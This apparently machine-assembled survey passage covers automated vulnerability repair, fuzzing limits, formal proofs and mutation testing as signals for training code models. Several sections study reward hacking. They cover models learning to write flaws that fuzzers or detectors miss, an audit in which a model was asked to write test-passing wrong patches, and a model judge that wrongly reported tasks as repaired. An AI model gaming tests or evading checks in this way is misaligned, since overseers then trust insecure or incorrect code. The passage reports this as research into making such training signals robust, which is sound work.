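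Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also notes that the company was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a repair programme that the paper discusses critically, and the most recent former employer of all the paper's authors. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is far more hostile but makes one useful point, that the study has no human success rate to compare with its 26%.

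### Writing a new exploit against each patch

P2Patch, built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, keeps testing a patch after it blocks the first exploit. One agent, the exploiter, turns a description of the flaw into a working exploit, and a second agent writes a patch that blocks it. The exploiter then attacks the patched program, looking for another way to trigger the same flaw. This repeats for up to four rounds, and the final patch must block every exploit that worked. FALCON's repair loop does much the same for newly written code. P2Patch's software prevents the exploiter from weakening the program and the patching agent from editing the exploits.

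The team tested P2Patch on 101 known flaws in Java and C/C++ projects, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 runs, the exploiter broke a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. Exploit replay alone would have accepted all 41 patches. Some of the new exploits may be minor variations on earlier ones, because the software rejected only exact repeats. Eight runs reached the fourth round, and in four of them the exploiter still produced another working exploit.

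To grade the final patches, the researchers wrote 390 exploits by hand and withheld them from the agents. The official fixes block 324 of these exploits but not the other 66. The table shows the percentage of exploits that the final patches blocked, averaged over the flaws. A flaw with no accepted patch counts as zero.

| What guided the repair | Exploits that the official fix blocks | Exploits that the official fix misses |
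|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.1 | 42.1 |
| Description and one working exploit | 80.9 | 47.1 |
| New exploits against each patch | 84.7 | 62.5 |

The new exploits therefore led to better patches, which did more than block the exploits the agent had seen. The new exploits helped most against attacks that the official fix misses, and adding them did not lower the score for any flaw.

Seeing the first exploit helped the agent little, and the effect could be due to chance. For one path traversal flaw, it made the repair worse. The agent that had seen the exploit closed only the route that exploit used, while the agent that worked from the description closed more routes. The exploiter did not find the routes that remained open.

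The full process cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt from the description. There was no comparison in which the extra money went to further attempts without new exploits, so part of the gain could come from extra work on the patch. A different model, GLM 5.2, found new exploits in 47% of its runs, and its final patches blocked 92.1% and 79.5% of the two groups of held-out exploits. GLM 5.2 also wrote the patches, so that improvement isn't due to better attacks alone.

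Iranmanesh and colleagues also graded LoopRepair, an earlier system that accepts a patch if it stops one crashing input. LoopRepair accepted a patch for 30 of 40 flaws. For just 10 of the 39 flaws that the team could grade, its patches blocked every exploit that the official fix blocks.

The same data allow a rough comparison with human repairs, which 1Password's study lacks. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found at least one exploit that still worked after the official fix, and the projects later closed 14 of these gaps. A model that repaired flaws as well as the maintainers did would therefore also leave many of them partly exploitable.

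### Repairing the cause

Wang, Basque and colleagues use the extra crashing inputs to help the model find the cause before it writes a patch. Their system, Kumushi, spends up to 12 hours fuzzing around the original exploit to collect different inputs that crash the program. It records which functions run on the way to each crash and uses CodeQL to add others that might affect the crash site. It then ranks these functions and gives the model the 20 that look most relevant.

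Kumushi produced patches that passed the automated checks for 85% of 178 C/C++ flaws, compared with 72% for PatchAgent, an earlier repair agent. Codex did about as well as Kumushi on the original exploit, the project's tests and the fuzzed variants.

Human experts compared the patches for the 144 flaws where both Kumushi and Codex had passed the automated checks, without knowing which system had written which patch. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged 37 pairs equal. If the two systems were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A pass/fail reward based on the automated checks would have given both patches in each pair the same score.

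## Fuzzing plateaus and what a silent finder proves

PatchBench's fuzzers ran for ten minutes on each task, and Kumushi's ran for up to 12 hours. A longer run usually finds more, but the gains shrink quickly, and eventually most fuzzers stop finding anything new. The program may then be sound, or the fuzzer may have reached the limit of what it can find.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

AFL and LibFuzzer, two of the most popular fuzzers, choose what to try next by looking at coverage, a record of which parts of the program each input reached. Someone first writes a harness, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the code under test, such as an image parser. The compiler then adds instructions that record each edge, meaning each jump from one block of code to another. After that, the fuzzer repeats the same cycle, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

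1. It picks an input from its corpus, the collection of inputs worth building on. At the start, this usually holds a few ordinary files.
2. It makes random changes to the input.
3. It runs the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes or a sanitizer stops it, the fuzzer saves the input as a finding.
5. If the input reached a new edge, or reached an old one notably more often, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus.

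The last step can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a parser accepts only files that begin with the letters GIF, and checks those letters one at a time. Three random bytes would match about once in 17 million tries. With coverage feedback, an input that begins with G reaches a new edge and enters the corpus, so the fuzzer can keep the G and work on the next letter. If it always changes the right byte, it needs about 256 tries per letter, or fewer than 800 in total.

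Coverage stops helping when a near miss looks the same as any other input. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without finding a problem. The function divides by zero if one field in the request equals 4,312. A value of 4,311 takes the same edges as a value of 7, so coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward 4,312.

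### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries slow down, using more than four years of processor time.

| Programs | Lines of code | Fuzzer | Length of a run | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects | 58.3 million | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 with known vulnerabilities | 2.0 million | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
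| 6 other open-source programs | 6.1 million | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one) | 10 |

Adding machines made it much faster to find the same bugs. On the programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding additional bugs in the same time took far more machines, because each doubling added only about as many bugs as the previous one. Code coverage mostly grew in the same way or more slowly. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

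A simple model explains both results. If a random input triggers bug $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of bugs found after $n$ runs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right].$$

The fuzzer will probably have found a given bug after about $1/p_i$ runs. Suppose it finds one bug after about 1,000 runs, the next after 2,000, the next after 4,000, and so on. Each new bug then takes as many additional runs as the fuzzer has already done. Finding the known bugs again takes a fixed number of runs, which can be split across more machines.

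Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that fuzzes for a month on 25,000 machines and finds nothing. It then rents a hundred times as many machines (2.5 million) for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month.

The machine counts are partly hypothetical. Böhme and Falk ran each fuzzer on one processor core and rescaled the clock, so that 64 minutes on one machine counted as one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly, which makes the results optimistic. The pattern also wouldn't hold if all bugs were equally easy to find, or if only one were left.

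A plateau is also not always final. When the team fuzzed the XML library libxml2 for three months, coverage rose steadily, then began to rise at a different rate. A better fuzzer can also change every $p_i$ at once, and several security researchers told Böhme and Falk that improving the fuzzer was a better investment than buying machines. Le and colleagues' results with different probe budgets are consistent with this, since a stronger attacker with a few probes found more than a weak one with many.

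### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to see

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because some animals are so rare that a survey may miss them. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their statistics to software testing. Each input is a sample, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as taking a particular branch, is a species. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is approximately

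$$\hat{U}(n) = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

Suppose that after a million runs, 50 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is 50 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. If we picked one of the million runs at random and treated it as though it hadn't happened yet, it would show something new only if it had a behaviour seen in no other run. That is true of 50 runs, assuming no run has two such behaviours. The next real run should have roughly the same chance of showing something new.

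The proven guarantee is fairly weak at this scale. It only keeps the mean squared error below $1/n$, which for a million runs still allows a typical error of 1 in 1,000, twenty times the estimate. In practice the estimate seems to be much more accurate.

The estimate also applies to campaigns that found no bugs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no run has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next run will expose one, because an error would be a new behaviour. A bound of 1 in 20,000 is still weak, because at a thousand runs a second it allows an error every 20 seconds on average.

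If each run had a probability $p$ of exposing an error, the probability that $n$ runs expose none would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is above about $3/n$. After a million runs that expose no error, an error rate above 3 in a million is therefore unlikely.

Both bounds assume that all runs, including the next one, are independent draws from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer only approximates this, because its corpus keeps changing. The bounds also don't apply to a different fuzzer, a new harness or a later version of the program.

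They also count only errors that the fuzzer can detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

An attacker who has read the code doesn't draw inputs at random, either. In the web server example, a fuzzer depends on chance to hit 4,312, but an attacker who has noticed the division can send that value directly.

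### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz shows what fuzzing can miss even at a very large scale. In 2017, Google reported that the service processed 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects, and it now covers more than 1,300. It works well on the bugs it can reach. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and concluded that the service often finds bugs quickly.

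A lack of bug reports from a fuzzer has sometimes meant that it hardly tested the project. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. It had two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. GitHub also reports that more than one project fails to build and so isn't fuzzed, although its developers may believe it is protected. Le and colleagues give a separate verdict to programs on which no valid probe ran, which would prevent this mistake.

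In other cases, fuzzers covered the main program but missed an important part. The PDF library Poppler had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also shipped with DjVuLibre, a library for an older format that OSS-Fuzz didn't include. A flaw in DjVuLibre let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened a malicious file. Exiv2, which handles image metadata, still had undiscovered flaws after more than three years of fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to researchers' habit of testing the code that reads files more than the code that writes them.

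When fuzzing has stopped finding bugs, a new harness or fuzzer can find more almost immediately. Security reviewers had already widely fuzzed and audited the image programs ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick before the programs were added to OSS-Fuzz. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours of adding each one, and that the total passed 425.

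Some flaws lie outside the limits that keep fuzzing fast. One in libxml2 needs an input larger than two gigabytes, but AFL caps inputs at one megabyte. Another, in Poppler, needs a counter to go up about four billion times. Demonstrating the Poppler flaw took 12 hours, while fuzzers typically allow each run 1 to 10 milliseconds.

Language models find flaws in a different way. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described two searches in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried fuzzing, then read the code, and found nothing until it changed methods again. In Ghostscript, it looked through the project's past changes, found a security fix, and discovered a vulnerability by looking for other places that needed the same fix. In the smart-card tool OpenSC, it searched for function calls that often cause trouble and found one that overflowed a buffer, on a line that fuzzers seldom reached because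 so many conditions had to hold first.

A third flaw, in the image library CGIF, came from the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but a carefully chosen image can violate it. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues point out that tests could cover every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the flaw, because triggering it requires a specific sequence of operations.

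The best-known example is in FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the mistake to 2003 and the vulnerability to a change in 2010. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536 of them, one real slice gets that number, and the decoder then writes outside its memory. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. They had covered the line for years, but not with the unusual value that triggers the bug.

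Carlini, Cheng and colleagues also gave three models one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest kind and about 100 of the next most severe. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of those two kinds and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

These examples can't show how often bugs remain when a fuzzer finds nothing, because people publish the bugs that fuzzers missed and seldom write about searches that found nothing. But the examples are not isolated. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, an unknown share of which had been fuzzed heavily.

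### What this means for training

A fuzzer could be a useful reward at first. Code that a model has just written has never been fuzzed, and Böhme and Falk expect most vulnerabilities in such code to turn up with relatively few resources. As the model learns to avoid the easy crashes, the signal fades. Suppose the fuzzer now finds a crash in one program out of 1,000. With GRPO and eight answers per prompt, the chance that a group contains at least one crash is

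$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

The other 99% of groups give the model no security signal. Each doubling of the fuzzing time per answer would help less than the last, for the reasons Böhme and Falk found. Noise would also make up a larger share of the remaining findings. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* lists timeouts, memory exhaustion and crashes that appear only on some runs as persistent problems.

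The fading signal is partly good news, since the easy crashes are gone. But the model may still write flaws like the one in FFmpeg, or flaws that never cause a crash. A team that keeps training on a fuzzer that no longer finds anything won't learn about these flaws, though a different finder might detect them at once.

The statistical estimates also become less reliable, because they assume that nobody chose the program for passing this fuzzer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, each with a flaw that the fuzzer triggers on average four times in a million runs. About 18 of them will survive a million runs by luck. If the team keeps those 18, the calculation above will wrongly put each one's error rate below 3 in a million. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because it also changes the code that the model writes next. It may remove flaws that the fuzzer triggers easily and leave,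 or even favour, those that it rarely triggers.

Published research has shown that programs can be made to resist fuzzers while keeping their bugs. Because those programs were altered on purpose, they can't show whether a fuzzer reward would lead a model to write similar ones. The training runs with REAL, PurpCode, FALCON and SecureVibe can't show this either, because they all used other finders.

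### Proof instead of silence

A machine-checked proof establishes that a stated property holds for every permitted input, whereas a fuzzer checks only the inputs it runs. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. The team turned existing fuzz harnesses into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the program behind each harness could not fail in the specified ways. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180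 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat.

The proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could never try them all, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. In 2017, OSS-Fuzz tried 10 trillion inputs a day, a number with 14 digits.

Requiring a proof catches every flaw the specification rules out, as long as the specification and the model of the computer are right. It also causes false alarms, because a sound program fails if nobody finds a proof for it. A reward based on proofs would therefore penalise some good code, especially if the prover were weak.

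The guarantees are also narrow in scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at 239 entry points. The libraries could still contain a logic bug that leaves the program running normally, or a flaw that needs a two-gigabyte input, like the one in libxml2.

The proofs also assume a modelled Linux system on a RISC-V processor, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. In October 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover the entire execution of a common type of x86 Linux program.

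*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes an experiment that ran a formally verified program 105 million times. The tests found no memory errors in the application code. They did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. In training, a model that wrote its own specifications could earn the reward by proving something trivial, much as a tester can earn it with trivial tests. Anthropic's team reduced that risk by starting from existing harnesses, but the proofs then have the same gaps as the harnesses. If a library's harnesses reach only a fifth of its code, as GStreamer's did, proofs built on them don't cover the rest.

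## Mutation testing as a measure of what a finder misses

Testing a finder that reports nothing on programs with known flaws can show what it misses. Mutation testing, which programmers have long used to judge their own tests, produces such programs by planting faults. A tool makes one small change to a copy of a sound program and runs the finder on this "mutant". It repeats this with many different changes and counts how many mutants the finder catches.

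Suppose a C program keeps ten items, numbered 0 to 9, and this function returns one of them:

```c
int get(int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= 10) return -1;
    return items[i];
}
```

The second line is a bounds check. Without it, a caller could ask for item 50 and receive whatever lies in memory beyond the list. The programmer has written two tests: `get(3)` must return the right item, and `get(50)` must return −1. A mutation tool might make these five changes:

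| Change | Effect | Caught by the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| `i >= 10` becomes `i > 10` | lets a caller read item 10, just outside the list | no |
| `i >= 10` becomes `i < 10` | refuses valid numbers and accepts large ones | yes |
| `i < 0` becomes `i <= 0` | refuses item 0 | no |
| the check disappears | lets a caller read far outside the list | yes |
| `i >= 10` becomes `i > 9` | none | impossible |

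The last mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves exactly like the original, so the tester sets it aside. The mutation score is the share of the others that the tests catch:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{caught}}{\text{all} - \text{equivalent}} = \frac{2}{5-1} = 50\%$$

The two tests already run every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%. Adding `get(10)` raises the mutation score to 75%, and adding `get(0)` raises it to 100%. In larger programs, nobody can reliably recognise every equivalent mutant. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier estimates that 10% to 23% of mutants are equivalent.

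The same count works for a vulnerability finder if it includes only mutants with a security flaw. The third mutant refuses a valid request but exposes nothing, so a finder should ignore it. With such mutants left out, the score estimates the finder's catch rate. Running the finder on the unchanged originals estimates its false alarm rate.

### Whether planted faults stand in for real ones

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out the two assumptions behind mutation testing in 1978. The first is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a few small edits would fix most real faults. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

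Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked the coupling effect on 357 real faults in five Java programs, using 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they ran the project's tests with and without the test that exposes it. If adding that test caught more mutants, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled. Of the other 95, 32 needed a stronger or new kind of mutation, and 63 resembled no obvious mutation.

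However, the link often rested on few mutants. When the extra test ran no new lines of code, it caught only about two more mutants on average, out of roughly 640 per fault.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a bigger test set catches more mutants and more real faults simply because it is bigger. They analysed 299 faults, 231 from Just and colleagues' collection and 68 from C programs. Across test sets of all sizes, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among sets of the same size, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.20. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault.

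High scores were still useful. For 197 of the 299 faults, the 10% of test sets with the highest mutation scores were significantly better at detecting the fault than random sets of the same size. For these faults, detection improved by an average of 11% in Java and 46% in C.

Google's experience is closer to the first result. Its tool shows programmers mutants that their tests missed in the lines they have just changed, at most one per line. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) studied almost 15 million mutants and found that programmers who saw more of them wrote more and better tests. They also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 70% of these, the tool would have reported a missed mutant in the change that introduced the bug, and the test added with the fix catches that mutant.

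They examined 50 of the remaining bugs by hand and found that 23 had no suitable mutation. Some were subtle configuration mistakes, and others were in the specification. Petrović and colleagues explain that mutation testing can help to show whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. Many security flaws are cases of the wrong algorithm, such as a web page that doesn't check whether the visitor is allowed to see it.

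These findings conflict less than they seem to. A bug counts as coupled if just one mutant among hundreds is suitable, and that mutant may prompt a programmer to write the right test. A correlation depends on all the mutants, most of which have little to do with the bug. Mutants therefore seem to be useful for suggesting new tests but a poor sample of real faults, and estimating a catch rate requires a good sample.

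Comparisons between tools may be more reliable. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java methods with known bugs. Models whose tests had higher mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the correlation was nearly as strong for test sets of equal size. This result rests on only 13 data points (two of the models ran in two modes). The correlation was weak among test sets by the same model. A team might therefore be able to use mutation scores to choose between finders, but would learn little from them about where the chosen one will fail.

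Zhao and colleagues also note that the method requires tests that pass on the original code. If the code already contains a bug, the tests that expose it fail from the start, and the score is meaningless. AI-written programs are often flawed, so someone has to establish that a program is sound before planting bugs in it.

### Mutants that resemble vulnerabilities

The evidence is thinner for security flaws. In *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) mutated the repaired code for 45 real vulnerabilities in Java projects. CodeBERT, a small language model, made the mutants by guessing replacements for one token at a time. A mutant counted as a mimic if it failed exactly the same tests as the original vulnerability. Only 3.9% of the mutants did, but together they mimicked 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities. This standard is looser than it sounds, because many of the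 vulnerabilities fail just one test.

In both examples that Garg and colleagues print, the mutant disables a check that the repair had added. This is a natural way to plant a vulnerability, but it works only where a defence already exists. We can learn little from it about flaws that arise because a program's overall design leaves no place for a check.

More capable models can introduce a chosen kind of flaw. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 a past privacy bug and asked it to introduce a similar one into other code. From 10,795 Android classes, it produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter were trivially equivalent to the original code, and a model that checked for equivalence kept 4,660. The system then wrote 571 tests to catch mutants that the existing tests had missed. Nearly half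 of these tests (277) ran no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests by line coverage would have discarded them.

Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Targeting privacy flaws evidently worked only some of the time, although the tests were useful for other reasons.

The mutants that tests miss can be the most informative. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, a 2026 paper on model-written mutants, examines 65 that got past even an extended set of tests. Nine were equivalent to the original code, and 49 were serious edge-case bugs. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that conventional mutants, by contrast, may include too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

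### Planting flaws to test the finders

In *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (2021), Ami, Cooper and colleagues applied mutation testing to static analysers that look for misuse of encryption. They catalogued 105 kinds of misuse from 20 years of research and industry sources, then planted 20,303 variants in Java and Android apps. They ran nine major detectors on these apps and found 19 undocumented flaws in the detectors, several of them in the basic design.

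Counting each flaw once for every detector it affected gives 76 cases. In 31 of these, the detector missed even the standard form of the misuse. The other 45 showed up only when the misuse was mutated, so a benchmark of textbook examples would have missed more than half of the cases. These figures count flaws in the tools and can't be converted into a catch rate.

For eight of the nine detectors, the documentation suggests uses such as compliance audits, where a programmer may be trying to get past the tool, so Ami and colleagues included hostile programmers in their tests. Training a code generator against a detector can similarly favor code that evades it.

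Görz and colleagues planted 141,278 faults, called mutants, in seven programs and ran four popular fuzzers on them, using about four years of processor time per fuzzer. The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached 31% of the mutants and caught 28% of those it reached, or 8.8% overall. A sanitizer raised this only to 9.1%. Few of the missed mutants would have crashed the program, but most would have changed its behavior, which can be a vulnerability in a security setting.

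LAVA-M, an older benchmark, gave the opposite impression. It consists of four standard Unix programs with planted bugs, more than 2,000 of them in one program. The bugs follow a simple pattern, and according to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), relatively simple techniques find them all. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports that modern fuzzers commonly find such bugs while real ones remain undiscovered. Later versions of the planting tool produced bugs that were harder to find but still differed significantly from real ones.

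Similar fuzzers can thus score under 10% or close to 100%, depending on the planted changes. The 8.8% underestimates the share of vulnerabilities a fuzzer catches, since some of those mutants were equivalent to the original code and many others were probably harmless. But relying on a perfect LAVA-M score would be much more dangerous, because it suggests that little is left to find.

A learned detector should get credit only when it flags the mutant and passes the original, because a detector that flags everything would catch every mutant. The two versions differ by only a few characters, so a detector can't tell them apart by length or general style. On CWEval source code, GPT-5.2 has a catch rate of 72% and a false alarm rate of 50%. A detector with those rates that judged the two versions independently would get both right for only 36% of pairs.

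### Wrong answers that training tests accept

The tests that supply rewards for coding models can also miss incorrect code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for these gaps with deliberately wrong patches instead of random faults. The main audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests and the start of the correct patch, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

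Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the correct one. On 11 tasks (22%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, that share averaged 58% over three runs, so this measurement depends on the attacker, just as FALCON's did. Some of the differences may be harmless. Only four of the 11 tasks had a difference on an input that the bug report mentioned.

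The comparison with the correct patch also prevented correct patches from being counted as wrong on three further tasks, where the attacker's patch was the correct fix or differed from it only trivially.

Closing the gaps was harder than finding them. Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to reject the wrong patches, and 105 of these gave a clear result when run on the correct patch. Of those, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it. Some tried to import code from the wrong place, and others expected the opposite of the documented behaviour.

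A model judge did not reliably notice faulty tests. Across four versions of the repair process, it approved 61 tests that Rajan could check by running them. It was wrong about 30 of these, of which 14 rejected the correct patch and 16 accepted both the correct patch and the wrong one. In the version that did not first try each test on the correct patch, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

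The audit's first version, from June 2026, shows the danger. It relied on the judge and reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired. Rajan corrected this after running the tests.

Wrong patches that passed their tests had already entered training data. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B fine-tuned it on 5,016 records of an agent's work, which they kept because each patch had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches, and 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case in the bug report. A model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless, though no person checked its labels.

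In a service that issues login tokens, one of the wrong fixes removed the checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. In a second training set, a patch sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site even when the setting meant to prevent this was on. Both passed their tests, so training that relied on ordinary functional tests had used insecure code as examples.

New tests can close such gaps if each one is checked by running the code. Rajan later confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the first training set and, for 290 of them, obtained a test that the correct patch passes and the wrong fix fails.

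Mutation also found gaps that attackers had missed. Rajan took the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in 780 known ways and submitted them to the tasks' graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only each table's row count and lowest value, so it gave full marks to a table with missing results. The single-attempt attacks had failed against all five graders, and an agent with an hour per task also failed against the four it finished.

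### From a mutation score to training

Two finders with the same overall mutation score can have very different effects in training. Suppose the mutants are spread evenly over ten types of flaw, and each finder catches 90% of them. The first misses a random 10% of each type, while the second catches every mutant of nine types and none of the last type. Only the first, used as a reward, discourages every type of flaw. If training against the second removed the nine types it catches, it would miss every flaw left in the model's code. Scoring finders on each type of flaw would reveal this weakness before training begins.

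Mutation testing can't reveal a weakness that no mutant represents. Mutation tools spread faults widely over a program, whereas training reinforces whatever earns the reward. Görz and colleagues found that 71 of 100 recent publicly listed vulnerabilities were coupled to a mutation. That is encouraging for flaws that people write, but those flaws were not selected for getting past a finder, as flaws produced by training can be.

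How much this matters depends on how training changes the model's habits. If training mostly preserves them, as in Zhang's experiment with weak unit tests, flawed programs sampled from the model would probably make better test cases than planted faults. If the model instead learns to write flaws it rarely wrote before, a score measured before training would overestimate how many the finder catches.
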